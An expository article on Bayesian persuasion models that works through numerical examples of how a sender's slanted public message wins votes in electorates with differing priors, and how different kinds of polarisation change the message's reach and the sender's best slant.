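# Voter Polarisation and Slanted Public Messages in Models of Persuasion

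## What are a slanted public message and a polarised electorate?

Economists and political scientists use models of persuasion to study how a government, a party or a news outlet can change votes by controlling what voters learn. In the simplest of these models, the sender's only tool is a message that the whole electorate sees, and the sender can slant the rule that produces it. Voters know about the slant and discount for it. They also disagree before the message arrives. Researchers use the models to work out how that disagreement affects the number of votes the message wins and how much the sender slants the rule.

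"Slant" and "polarisation" each have several meanings in this literature, so this section begins with a simple model in which both can be defined precisely.

### The basic model

Voters choose between candidate A and candidate B. They don't know the *state*, which is whether A is good or bad. Each voter has a *prior* p, the probability she assigns to A being good before she hears anything, and p differs from voter to voter. The model has a continuum of voters, like the points on a line, so its results are shares of the electorate.

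The sender wants votes for A whether A is good or bad. It sends one *public signal*, either favourable or unfavourable to A. It sends the favourable message with probability g if A is good and with probability s, the *slant*, if A is bad. In the basic model g = 1, so the sender always sends the favourable message when A is good. The message then reveals the truth if s = 0 and carries no information if s = 1, because it is always favourable. After seeing the message, a voter updates her prior to a *posterior* by Bayes' rule and votes for A if the posterior is at least 1/2.

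Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a prior of 0.4 means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a message is its probability when A is good divided by its probability when A is bad. This ratio is g/s for the favourable message and (1 − g)/(1 − s) for the unfavourable one. If g = 1, the second ratio is zero because an unfavourable message appears only when A is bad, so everyone who sees one becomes certain that A is bad.

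Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022), in *Social Media and Democracy*, work through a rule with s = 0.7, under which the sender praises a bad A seven times in ten. A voter who starts at 55% has prior odds of about 1.22. The favourable message multiplies these odds by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which raises them to 1.75 and her posterior to 64%. A voter who starts at 45% goes from odds of 0.82 to 1.17, a posterior of 54%. She would have chosen B and now chooses A, although she knows how often the sender praises a bad A.

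The message multiplied both voters' odds by 1.43, so the first voter's odds are still about one and a half times the second's. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, prove more generally that if two people agree on how a message comes about, one person's posterior and the two priors determine the other's posterior, whatever the message was. A public message with a known slant therefore shifts all voters' beliefs in the same direction and keeps them in the same order.

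Voters' priors can differ because of private information or plain differences of opinion. In the example from Gradwohl and colleagues, the 55% and 45% priors come from private tips, each slightly more accurate than a coin toss. In the basic model, voters simply "agree to disagree", as Alonso and Câmara put it. Each knows that others have different priors but does not treat their opinions as evidence. Voters can disagree in this way even if they update their beliefs flawlessly, and such disagreement can arise where no record or experiment exists that would settle the matter.

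### When everyone starts from the same belief

The framework comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which studies whether a sender can change a rational person's choice purely by deciding what information she will get. In its example, a prosecutor tries to persuade a judge to convict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7. The judge then convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

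Now take an electorate in which every voter has the prior 0.4. With no message, everyone votes for B. With a truthful one, everyone votes for A 40% of the time. As the sender raises s, the favourable message goes out more often and carries less weight. Voters follow it as long as their posterior odds, 2/3 × 1/s, are at least 1, which means as long as s is no higher than 2/3. At s = 2/3 the favourable message goes out whenever A is good and two times in three when A is bad:

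0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8

So A wins every vote 80% of the time, twice as often as with a truthful message. At s = 0.7 the posterior would be 49% and A would never get a vote. The best slant is therefore the largest one that still persuades voters.

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the result by noting that Bayes' rule requires a voter's posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, to average to her prior. Here 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. They show that this is the only constraint, so the sender can choose any distribution of posteriors with that average. Pushing her belief above 0.5 when she votes for A, or leaving it above zero when she votes for B, makes a vote for A less likely overall. The best rule therefore leaves her belief at either 0.5 or zero, and for a shared prior p below one half it wins the vote with probability 2p. The calculation assumes that an undecided voter picks A. If she picked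 B, the sender would lower s slightly and win almost as often.

Voters gain nothing from the message. Without it, they vote for B and are right 60% of the time. With it, they receive favourable news 80% of the time and are then right half the time, and they receive unfavourable news 20% of the time and are then always right. They are therefore still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6). *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that this holds generally when the sender has only one person to persuade, because the sender's best rule leaves that person exactly indifferent whenever she says yes.

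When voters share a prior, a public message persuades either all of them or none. If their priors differ, a message that raises one voter's belief to exactly 1/2 leaves more doubtful voters still choosing B, so the sender has to decide which voters to give up on.

### What commitment assumes

The calculation also depends on *commitment*, which means that the sender fixes the reporting rule before knowing the state, voters learn the rule, and the sender then keeps to it. If the sender could instead choose the message after learning that A is bad, it would always choose the favourable one. Voters would expect this and treat the slant as 1, so an electorate with a prior of 0.4 would always vote for B, and the sender would do worse than under commitment.

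The assumption is fairly realistic for some senders. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and that medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol anyone. A state broadcaster works under no such rule. In *Informational Autocrats, Diverse Societies*, where the sender is an autocrat who controls the media, Molavi and Gitmez (2024) defend commitment in other ways. They interpret the sender's rule as an editorial line, which the owner sets in advance and reporters and editors apply from day to day. They also argue that readers who follow an outlet for years can count how often it praises the government, even if they cannot verify each piece of praise. An outlet that must keep to its usual frequency can only move praise from one occasion to another, and a sender who values support equally in both states gains nothing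 by doing so. This second argument suits a daily newspaper better than a single announcement on the eve of an election, because the announcement has no track record.

If neither defence persuades, the model still gives an upper limit, since Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no sender with less power to commit can gain more from communicating. A sender can sometimes reach that limit with less commitment. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, surveys models in which the sender can sometimes overwrite the message. In the 0.4 electorate, a sender who can overwrite 10% of messages can announce an official slant of 0.63. Voters allow for the tampering, the overall slant comes to 2/3, and the sender still wins 80% of the time. Persuasion fails completely only when the sender can overwrite more than two-thirds of messages.

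### Why voters vote sincerely

Voters in the basic model vote for whichever candidate looks better to them, which political scientists call *sincere voting*. A voter may instead reason that her vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and consider what would have to be true for that to happen. On a jury that must be unanimous, for example, a juror's vote to convict decides the case only if all the others have also voted to convict, in which case they probably saw signs of guilt. She may then vote to convict even if the evidence suggests innocence to her. Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 1996 that voters who reason like this may do better by not voting sincerely, even under the conditions of the classic theorem in favour of majority rule.

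In a continuum of voters, the chance that one vote breaks a tie is exactly zero, so this reasoning does not apply. Voters need another motive, and the conference version of *Social Media and Democracy* assumes an expressive one, in which people get some satisfaction from backing the right candidate. The paper also notes that empirical studies usually find some strategic voters, but that a large majority are not strategic.

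With a single public message, it hardly matters whether voters are assumed to vote sincerely or strategically. A strategic voter considers what a tie would reveal about other voters' private information. If everyone has seen the same message and nobody has private information, she learns nothing about A from a tie and votes as she would have done sincerely, as Alonso and Câmara point out in *Persuading Voters*. The assumption matters more once voters have private information of their own. Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Large Elections*, study strategic voters with such information and find that a sender who gives them further private information can bring about any outcome it likes in each state, in at least one equilibrium. A sender with one public message and sincere voters cannot do this.

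### Three things called slant

In the basic model, slant is a tilt in the reporting rule. Gradwohl and colleagues measure it as the probability of wrongly favouring A minus the probability of wrongly favouring B, or s − (1 − g) in the notation here. When g = 1, this equals s. A rule that errs one time in five in each direction has zero slant, so an outlet can be unslanted and still often wrong.

Slant can also mean leaving things out. Suppose a newsroom never prints a falsehood and always obtains a damaging story when A is bad, but suppresses it two times in three. A reader who knows how often it does this will treat silence exactly as she would treat a favourable message with s = 2/3, so the arithmetic above still applies. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that if the sender may withhold findings, but voters know what it investigated and can verify whatever it publishes, the possible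 outcomes are the same as under full reporting. These results depend on what readers know about the sender. Molavi and Gitmez list covert censorship among the methods of modern autocrats, and censorship is covert when readers cannot tell how often there was a story to suppress. An outlet may also drop or distort a story for commercial reasons, because its customers would dislike it. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models newspapers that have no candidate to promote but slant towards what their readers already believe.

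In a third group of models, slant is a shift in the outlet's report whose size readers do not know. If a newspaper always adds five points to A's poll numbers and everyone knows it, readers can subtract five and recover the true number. If they do not know the shift, a surprisingly good number for A may mean that A is doing well or that the newspaper favours A more than they had thought, and readers with different priors will weigh these explanations differently. Readers then have to learn about the outlet's slant as well as about A. *Discerning media bias within a network of political allies* (2025) treats the slant as the unknown bias of a coin, which people estimate from the outlet's output and from what their political allies think. The guarantee that everyone moves in the same direction assumed that readers knew the outlet's rule, so it can fail here.

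### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about stakes

Polarisation needs an equally careful definition. So far every voter has required a posterior of 1/2, but voters may also differ in how sure they want to be. Molavi and Gitmez give each citizen a cost c, between 0 and 1, of supporting the leader. A citizen gains 1 − c if she supports a good leader, loses c if she supports a bad one, and gets zero if she withholds support. Her expected gain from support is her posterior that the leader is good minus c, so she supports the leader when that posterior is at least c. In an election, a voter with c = 0.8 worries more about supporting a bad A, while a voter with c = 0.2 worries more about missing a good one.

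A posterior of at least c means posterior odds of at least c/(1 − c). Substituting Bayes' rule and moving c to the other side gives the condition for voting for A:

prior odds × (1 − c)/c × likelihood ratio ≥ 1

This is the same condition as for an ordinary voter, with a threshold of 1/2, whose prior odds are the original odds times (1 − c)/c. Suppose Ann has a prior of 0.4 and c = 0.5, and Ben has a prior of 0.5 and c = 0.6. Ann's adjusted odds are 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, and Ben's are 1 × 0.4/0.6, which is also 2/3. They will vote the same way after every message, so election returns can't be used to tell that Ann doubts A while Ben is only cautious. Molavi and Gitmez use this equivalence to combine differences in priors and in c into one distribution of thresholds, the "virtual density".

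Surveys can separate them. Suppose a survey asks Ann and Ben how likely A is to be good, and they answer candidly. Before the message, Ann says 40% and Ben says 50%. After a favourable message with s = 2/3, Ann says 50% and Ben says 60%.

Differences in beliefs and differences in preferences also have different effects on welfare. By their own estimates, Ann and Ben both break even from following that message. If an outside observer has good reason to think that the right probability is 0.4, the observer will agree about Ann but calculate Ben's average payoff as 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.6, a loss of 0.08. Ben loses because he began too hopeful and the message led him to a choice that his own caution should have ruled out. Someone who cares only about who wins can ignore the difference between beliefs and preferences, but it matters for whether slanted news harms voters. In their paper on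 heterogeneous priors, Alonso and Câmara caution that one can always rewrite a difference in beliefs as a difference in payoffs, but the rewritten payoffs are often hard to interpret or defend.

When c is between 0 and 1, every voter would vote for A if she knew A was good and against A if she knew A was bad. *Persuading Voters* says that such voters "agree under full information". In everyday use, "polarisation" often refers to people who would disagree even then, such as partisans who would vote against A however good A is, and whose votes a message about A's quality therefore cannot change.

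### Spread, camps and the median

An electorate can become "more polarised" in more than one way, whether voters differ in priors or in thresholds. The table shows the percentage of voters at each of five priors in five invented electorates.

| Electorate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
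| Wider spread | 15 | 22 | 26 | 22 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Two camps | 10 | 35 | 10 | 35 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Emptied middle | 30 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Moved median | 25 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The standard deviation alone does not show whether voters are divided into camps. The second electorate has a wider spread than the third, but its largest group is in the centre, and most people would call the third one polarised.

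Molavi and Gitmez call a society monolithic if its distribution has a single peak, as in the first two rows, and divided if it has a single dip, as in the fourth. Although their paper once circulated under the title "Polarization and Media Bias", they don't call the divided society polarised, because the word usually suggests a few groups whose members are similar to each other and far from those in other groups. That description is closer to the third row. Other political scientists do use "polarised" for the fourth.

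In the last row, voters have moved against A and, if anything, agree with one another more than before. A sender would find this electorate harder to win because its voters start out less favourable to A, not because they disagree. Similarly, the sender in the prosecutor example had a harder task at a prior of 0.3 than at 0.4, with only one judge to convince. Two real electorates will often differ in both median and spread, so a comparison has to hold the median fixed to isolate the effect of polarisation on votes.

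## How far does a given slant move a polarised electorate?

A broadcaster that cannot change its slant before an election may still get very different results from different electorates. With g = 1, its favourable message multiplies a voter's prior odds by 1/s, and she votes for A if the result is at least 1:

p/(1 − p) × 1/s ≥ 1, which means p ≥ s/(1 + s)

Anyone whose prior is below the cut-off s/(1 + s) votes for B even after a favourable message about A. Let F(x) be the share of voters whose priors are below x. The message has a *reach* of 1 − F(s/(1 + s)), the share of the electorate that votes for A after seeing it. The table shows the cut-off for five slants. The last column is the probability of a favourable message, q + (1 − q)s, for a sender whose prior q is 0.4.

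| Slant s | Likelihood ratio 1/s | Lowest prior that leads to a vote for A | Probability of a favourable message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |

At s = 0.1, the message persuades even a voter who gives A a one-in-ten chance of being good. At s = 0.75, it persuades only doubters who put that chance within about seven percentage points of one half, and at s = 1 it persuades nobody. More slant makes good news more frequent, but fewer voters act on it. This trade-off is central to Molavi and Gitmez's model.

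A gets no votes after an unfavourable message, so A's expected share of the vote is:

expected support = [q + (1 − q)s] × [1 − F(s/(1 + s))]

Only the second bracket depends on the electorate, and only through the share of voters below the cut-off. If the slant is fixed, polarisation changes A's expected support only when it moves voters across the cut-off. At s = 1/2, for example, lowering a voter's prior from 0.10 to 0.01 does not change that support, because the message could not persuade her at either prior.

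### The same message in two electorates

If a sender has q = 0.4 and s = 1/2, the cut-off is 1/3 and good news arrives 70% of the time. The electorate has three groups of equal size, whose priors in the first version are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. Without a message, all three vote for B. Because all three priors are above 1/3, good news moves every vote to A, and A's expected support rises from 0 to 70%.

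If the outer groups move apart, to 0.10 and 0.70, the median and mean both stay at 0.40. Without a message, only the 0.70 group votes for A, so A gets 33% of the vote. After good news, the middle group also votes for A, while the 0.10 group stays with B. A therefore gets two-thirds of the vote 70% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an expected 47%. The message raises A's expected vote share by about 13 points, compared with 70 in the first electorate.

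Those 13 points are the difference between a gain and a loss. The middle group is a third of the electorate and comes over 70% of the time, which adds 23 points. The 0.70 group would have voted for A if the broadcaster had stayed silent, but it deserts A whenever the news is bad. That happens 30% of the time and costs 10 points. For any electorate, the change in A's expected support is:

[q + (1 − q)s] × (share with priors from s/(1 + s) up to 1/2) − (1 − q)(1 − s) × (share with priors of 1/2 or more)

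Polarisation hurts this sender in two ways. It makes some doubters impossible for the message to persuade. It turns others into supporters before they hear the message, which can then only risk losing their support, whereas the first electorate had no supporters to lose.

The 10-point loss depends on g = 1, which makes an unfavourable message proof that A is bad. If the sender also withheld praise from a good A at least 22% of the time, an unfavourable message would be weak enough evidence that the 0.70 group would keep supporting A. A favourable message would then be weaker evidence too, so the sender would not simply regain the 10 points.

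None of this matters to a sender who cares only about winning. A wins a majority 70% of the time in both electorates, because the middle group decides the result in each and its prior is the same in both. Polarisation can therefore change A's vote share without changing how often A wins, and this difference matters under majority rule.

### Equal shifts in log odds

It is tempting to conclude that the 0.10 group resisted the message. In fact it responded exactly as much as the others. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives:

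log posterior odds = log prior odds + log(1/s)

The last term is the same for every voter. At s = 1/2 it is log 2, or about 0.69, so good news raises every voter's log odds by 0.69. The 0.10 group started too far from even odds for a shift of that size to change its vote.

The same shift in log odds changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. The favourable message raises 0.10 to 0.18, 0.40 to 0.57 and 0.70 to 0.82, which are gains of 8, 17 and 12 points. The largest gains go to people slightly below one half, because doubling the odds of something very unlikely still leaves it unlikely, and something nearly certain has little room to rise. Both outer groups become more favourable to A, but the gap between them grows from 60 points to 64. A pollster who asked for probabilities would therefore report that the electorate had become more divided, even though the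 gap in log odds had not changed.

The same favourable message can widen the gap between some groups' beliefs and narrow it between others. For someone with prior p, let D = p + (1 − p)s be the probability they gave to the favourable message before it arrived. After the message, the gap between two people is their old gap multiplied by s/(D₁ × D₂), so it grows only if D₁ × D₂ is less than s, which is 0.5 here. For the outer groups, D is 0.55 and 0.85, which gives a product of 0.47, so they end up further apart. For the groups at 0.40 and 0.70, the product is 0.60, and their gap shrinks from 30 points to 25. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that whenever two people have different priors, some source of information could widen this gap, though not by moving them in opposite directions.

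Voters who disagree only about the stakes can produce the same election results without a gap in beliefs. Suppose all three groups think A has a 0.40 chance of being good, but they require confidence of 0.86, 0.50 and 0.22 before they will support A. They then vote like the 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 groups after every message, but good news raises every group's belief from 0.40 to 0.57.

### Who is doing the expecting?

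The 47% figure for the polarised electorate uses the sender's prior, which is the right choice for studying what the sender will do. Molavi and Gitmez likewise calculate expected support from the autocrat's own prior. But voters in the same electorate would forecast different results. Someone in the 0.10 group thinks good news will arrive 55% of the time and so expects A to get 37% of the vote. Someone in the 0.70 group puts the chance of good news at 85% and expects A to get 57%. They agree on how each voter would react to each message and differ only on how likely each message is. They therefore also agree that A would average 67% of the vote if A is good and 33% if A is bad.

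The same two people also hold different expectations about each other's beliefs. Since a voter's posteriors average to her prior, she cannot expect a message to move her own belief in a particular direction, but she can expect it to move someone else's. With g = 1, person 1 expects person 2's posterior to average:

p₂ × D₁/D₂

Person 1 expects person 2's belief after the message to average D₁ × p₂/D₂, where D₁ is the probability person 1 gives to good news and p₂/D₂ is the belief person 2 will hold after good news. (After bad news that belief is zero.) If person 1 has the lower prior, D₁ is less than D₂, so she expects person 2's belief to fall. At s = 1/2, someone at 0.10 expects the belief of someone at 0.70 to fall to 0.45 on average, since she thinks bad news is quite likely. The person at 0.70 expects the other's belief to rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on average. If the slant is 1/4, these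 averages become 0.29 and 0.24. If the message is truthful, they become 0.10 and 0.70, so each person expects the other's belief to equal, on average, his or her own prior.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that this pattern is general. When two people have different priors, each expects information to move the other's belief towards his or her own prior, never past it, and expects a more informative source to move it further. Here, one source is more informative than another if adding random noise to its reports would reproduce the other's. A less slanted broadcaster is more informative in this sense, because randomly turning some of its unfavourable messages into favourable ones produces the more slanted rule. With more than two possible states, the theorem needs conditions on how the priors and the messages are ordered, but with two states it holds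 without them.

The 2019 version gives a short proof for two states. Because both people apply the same likelihood ratio, the supporter's posterior is a function of the sceptic's. This function is concave, rising steeply while the sceptic's belief is low and flattening as it approaches 1. A more informative source spreads the sceptic's posteriors further apart without changing their average. Spreading out a quantity lowers the average of any concave function of it, so the supporter's expected posterior falls from the sceptic's point of view. The sceptic's posterior is a convex function of the supporter's, so the sceptic's expected posterior rises from the supporter's point of view.

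Both people therefore expect to disagree less afterwards, even though one of the possible messages would widen their gap. At s = 1/2, good news leaves the outer groups 64 points apart and bad news leaves them in complete agreement. The sceptic gives good news a 55% chance and so expects an average gap of 35 points, while the supporter expects a gap of 55, both below the original 60. Their reasons are incompatible, since each expects most of the change to come from the other.

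However, the average belief in A and A's vote can move in opposite directions. The sceptic expects the message in the polarised electorate to lower the average belief in A from 0.40 to 0.29 but raise A's vote from 33% to 37%. Supporters' belief drops to zero after bad news, but each of them has only one vote to withdraw, and the middle group needs only a modest rise in belief to switch. Kartik and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this kind, since their theorem concerns average beliefs and, in their applications, each party's payoff is proportional to another's belief. A vote changes only when belief crosses a cut-off, so it is not proportional to belief.

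People seem to share the basic expectation. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) asked 202 Americans to judge factual statements, such as whether rhino horn is made of keratin, and then to predict how other people would revise their judgements. Each participant learned that a group of earlier participants had all given the same prior, and that each member had then received a signal with a stated accuracy of 65% or 90%. Without seeing the signals, the participant predicted the group's average posterior. Participants who shared the group's prior expected little or no change in the average. Those who disagreed expected it to move towards their own prior, as the theorem implies.

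But their expectations hardly responded to accuracy. They thought the weaker signal would bring the group 12 points closer to them and the stronger one 17. Bayes' rule implies a much bigger difference. For someone with a prior of 20% predicting a group with a prior of 70%, the expected shift is 4 points with the weaker signal and 30 with the stronger. Accuracy had a substantial effect only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. On three politically sensitive statements, including one on how much of its budget the United States spends on foreign aid, participants expected a shift of about 10 points from either signal.

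Agranov and Detkova trace most of this to people's predictions of how others would react to a known signal. Where Bayes' rule implies a 10-point difference between two posteriors, people's own posteriors differed by about 6 points and their predictions for others by only about 4. The signals erred equally often in both directions, so the experiment tested the theorem and not slanted news. But the results suggest that people on opposite sides of a political question may see little point in giving each other better information, even where it would work.

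### Which kinds of polarisation weaken the message

In the three-group example, spreading the electorate out reduced the sender's expected support by 23 points. Whether spreading voters out reduces support in other cases depends on where they start.

The answer is clear under the definition of polarisation in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025). A voter is more centrist the closer she is to indifference given what she already knows. An electorate becomes more polarised if, for every position, fewer voters are more centrist than that position. In terms of priors, their cumulative distribution F rises or stays the same at every point below 1/2, and falls or stays the same at every point above it. Economists had used similar conditions to compare risks and study product design, but Ginzburg notes that they had not applied them to political polarisation.

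The cut-off s/(1 + s) is below 1/2 whenever the slant s is less than 1. Polarisation of this kind can therefore increase but not reduce the share of voters the message cannot persuade, and it leaves the number of A's initial supporters unchanged. So it either weakens a message of any given slant or leaves its effect unchanged.

This assumes that everyone sees the message. In Ginzburg's own model, voters must make an effort to discover a fact, and those near indifference gain most from knowing it because it is most likely to change their vote. Polarisation leaves fewer such voters, so a smaller share of the electorate becomes informed. If voters had to seek out the broadcast, a polarised audience would probably be smaller as well as harder to persuade. Denter and Ginzburg (2026) also find in *Troll Farms* that polarisation limits a sender who can only drown out voters' other information with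 fake messages, because polarised voters tend to need stronger signals to change sides.

Electorates can also spread out around a centre other than 1/2, and then a fixed slant may become more effective. If q = 0.4 and s = 1/2 as before, and the three groups have priors of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the message wins nobody because all the priors are below 1/3. If the priors spread to 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, the message can win the last group, and A's expected support rises from 0 to 23%. The sender benefits from disagreement here because the message could not persuade the typical voter.

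Something similar can happen in an electorate that favours A. With priors of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, A gets every vote if the broadcaster says nothing, and the message reduces A's share to 70%. With priors of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, A starts with 67% and the message raises it to 70%. The message's reach was already complete in the first electorate, and the message gains A votes in the second because polarisation has created some doubters it can persuade.

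When an electorate spreads out around a centre m, the spread reduces a broadcaster's reach if m is above the cut-off s/(1 + s) and increases it if m is below. Equivalently, the spread reduces reach if s is below m/(1 − m), the most slant that a voter with prior m will tolerate and still follow good news, and increases it if s is above. This limit is 2/3 at m = 0.4 and 1/4 at m = 0.2. The same spread can therefore help one broadcaster and hurt another. When the groups at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 moved apart, the broadcaster with s = 1/2 gained. A broadcaster with s = 0.1 would have reached all three groups beforehand and would lose the group that moved to 0.05, so its expected support would fall from 46% to 31%.

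Greater reach does not always mean that the message adds more votes. If the spread moves voters past 1/2 as well as past the cut-off, they would support A without any message, and bad news can now drive them away. The sender gains most from sceptics who move into the range between s/(1 + s) and 1/2.

Some pairs of electorates have no fixed ranking, such as the wider-spread and two-camp electorates in the previous section's table. At s = 1/4 the message reaches 85% of the wider-spread electorate and 90% of the two-camp one. At s = 1/2 the order reverses, and it reaches 63% and 55%. Their distributions cross more than once, and neither is more polarised than the other in Ginzburg's sense. The two-camp electorate has a large group at 0.3, which is just within the message's reach at s = 1/4 and just outside it at s = 1/2.

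## Does a persuader slant more or less when voters disagree more?

A sender who can choose its slant has to weigh how often it praises A against how many voters the praise convinces. With g = 1, its expected support is the formula from the previous section:

expected support = [q + (1 − q)s] × [1 − F(x)], where x = s/(1 + s)

Raising s increases the first bracket and reduces the second. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Gitmez and Sonin (2023) describe this as a trade-off between the intensity of propaganda and its credibility.

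Suppose the priors have a smooth density f, so that f(x) measures how many voters are right at the cut-off. A small increase in s adds good news at the rate 1 − q, and each extra favourable message wins everyone above the cut-off. It also raises the cut-off at the rate 1/(1 + s)², and the voters it passes stop responding to good news. Unless the best slant is 0 or 1, the two effects balance at the best slant:

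(1 − q) × [1 − F(x)] = [q + (1 − q)s] × f(x)/(1 + s)²

A sender slants less when there are many voters at the cut-off compared with the number above it. If polarisation leaves few voters near the cut-off, the sender loses few votes by slanting more, so a sender with poor reach does not necessarily gain by slanting less.

The sender's own prior also matters, because a sender who is confident in A expects to have good news to report anyway and so gains less from inventing some. If voters' priors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a sender with q below 1/2 does best by revealing nothing, and one with q above 1/2 does best by telling the truth.

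All this assumes g = 1. A sender can sometimes do better by also criticising a good A part of the time. Reducing the whole electorate to a single curve makes it easier to find the best possible rule.

### One voter who stands for the rest

Imagine a voter who shares the sender's prior q, and let μ be her belief that A is good after some message. Since everyone sees the same message, her belief determines every other voter's. Alonso and Câmara give the formula for a voter with prior p:

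posterior = μ(p/q) / [μ(p/q) + (1 − μ)(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The formula does not mention g or s, so it holds for any rule the sender might choose.

Molavi and Gitmez call the voter with prior q the representative citizen and describe everyone else in terms of her. A voter with prior p, who needs a posterior of at least c before supporting A, supports A whenever μ reaches a threshold t, where:

t/(1 − t) = [c/(1 − c)] × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

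With q = 0.4 and c = 1/2, a voter with prior 0.4 has a threshold of 0.5. A sceptic with prior 0.2 has a threshold of 8/11, so she supports A only if the news raises the representative citizen's belief to about 0.73. A voter with prior 0.6 has a threshold of 4/13 and keeps supporting A unless the news lowers that belief below about 0.31.

The virtual density, h, is the distribution of these thresholds. H(μ) is the share of voters with thresholds no higher than μ, which is also A's share of the vote when the representative citizen believes μ. The sender's problem is now the same as persuading a single voter, except that the sender's payoff rises gradually along H instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

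The virtual density depends on the sender as well as the voters, because the sender's prior, q, appears in the formula for t. Two senders with different priors therefore have different virtual densities even when they face the same electorate.

Disagreement can make persuasion worthwhile where it would otherwise be pointless. Alonso and Câmara note that it does not give the sender "more ways" to persuade, because whatever the voters think, the sender can produce only distributions of μ that average to q, and can produce any of those. But suppose a person's support rises in proportion to her belief. If she shares the sender's prior, no message can raise her expected support, because her posteriors average to her prior. If her prior is 0.2 and the sender's is 0.4, the sender expects revealing the truth to double her support. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the state has three or more possible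 values, a sender who disagrees with such a person almost always gains from some message, even if the person starts out more hopeful than the sender.

### Two camps and the concave envelope

The best rule can be found from a graph of A's vote share H(μ) against μ. A rule with two messages gives two points on this curve, one for the belief each message produces. Its expected support is the height at μ = q of the straight line joining them, because the two beliefs must average to q. The best achievable support is therefore the height at q of the *concave envelope* of H, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below H. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph.

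If all voters have the prior 0.4, H is zero below μ = 0.5 and 100% from there on. The string runs straight from zero at μ = 0 to 100% at μ = 0.5, so its height at 0.4 is 80%. It touches the graph at 0 and 0.5, so the sender should produce these beliefs. That gives g = 1 and s = 2/3, as in the basic model.

Now divide the voters into two equal camps with priors of 0.2 and 0.6. The average prior is still 0.4, but the graph has two steps, one to 50% at μ = 4/13 and another to 100% at μ = 8/11. The string runs from the origin to the top of the first step and then to the top of the second. Since q = 0.4 lies between 0.31 and 0.73, the best rule produces those two beliefs. They average to 0.4 only if the higher one occurs 22% of the time:

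0.78 × 4/13 + 0.22 × 8/11 = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.4

A gets every vote 22% of the time and half the votes otherwise, so expected support is 61%, compared with 50% if the sender says nothing.

The same calculation gives the reporting rule. The probability that the news is good and A is good is 0.22 × 8/11 = 0.16. A is good with probability 0.4, so g = 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. The remaining 0.06 is the probability that the news is good but A is bad. A is bad with probability 0.6, so s = 0.06/0.6 = 0.1.

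This sender's outlet criticises A 60% of the time when A is good. Gradwohl and colleagues measure slant as s − (1 − g), which gives the outlet a slant of −0.5, a strong tilt against the candidate the sender is trying to elect.

The harsh coverage helps A with both camps. The sceptics believe the outlet's praise because it rarely praises a bad A. Good news is four times as likely when A is good as when A is bad, which is just enough to raise their odds from 1/4 to 1. The supporters know that the outlet usually criticises A either way, with probability 0.6 when A is good and 0.9 when A is bad. Criticism therefore multiplies their odds by only 2/3, from 1.5 to exactly 1, and they stay with A.

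Every simpler rule does worse. The rule that was best for a single prior of 0.4, with g = 1 and s = 2/3, never persuades the sceptics and loses the supporters whenever the message is unfavourable, so it yields 40%, less than silence. With g = 1, the best slant is s = 1/4, which is low enough to win the sceptics and yields 55%. If the sender instead makes the favourable message reliable, with s = 0, it can praise a good A at most one time in three, because praising it more often would make the unfavourable message damaging enough to lose the supporters. This rule yields 57%.

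Neither camp expects to gain from the best rule, because the supporters vote for A whatever they hear and the sceptics are exactly indifferent when they switch.

If two camps start with the same prior of 0.4 and move apart by equal steps, the sender at first keeps g = 1 and reduces s so that the more doubtful camp still follows good news. By the time the priors reach about 0.24 and 0.56, the slant has fallen from 0.67 to 0.31 and expected support from 80% to 59%. The sender then switches its outlet from mostly favourable to mostly critical news. After that, support rises as the camps move further apart, reaching 64% when the priors are 0.1 and 0.7. Stronger supporters stay supportive even after worse news, so the sender can make good news more reliable to persuade the sceptics.

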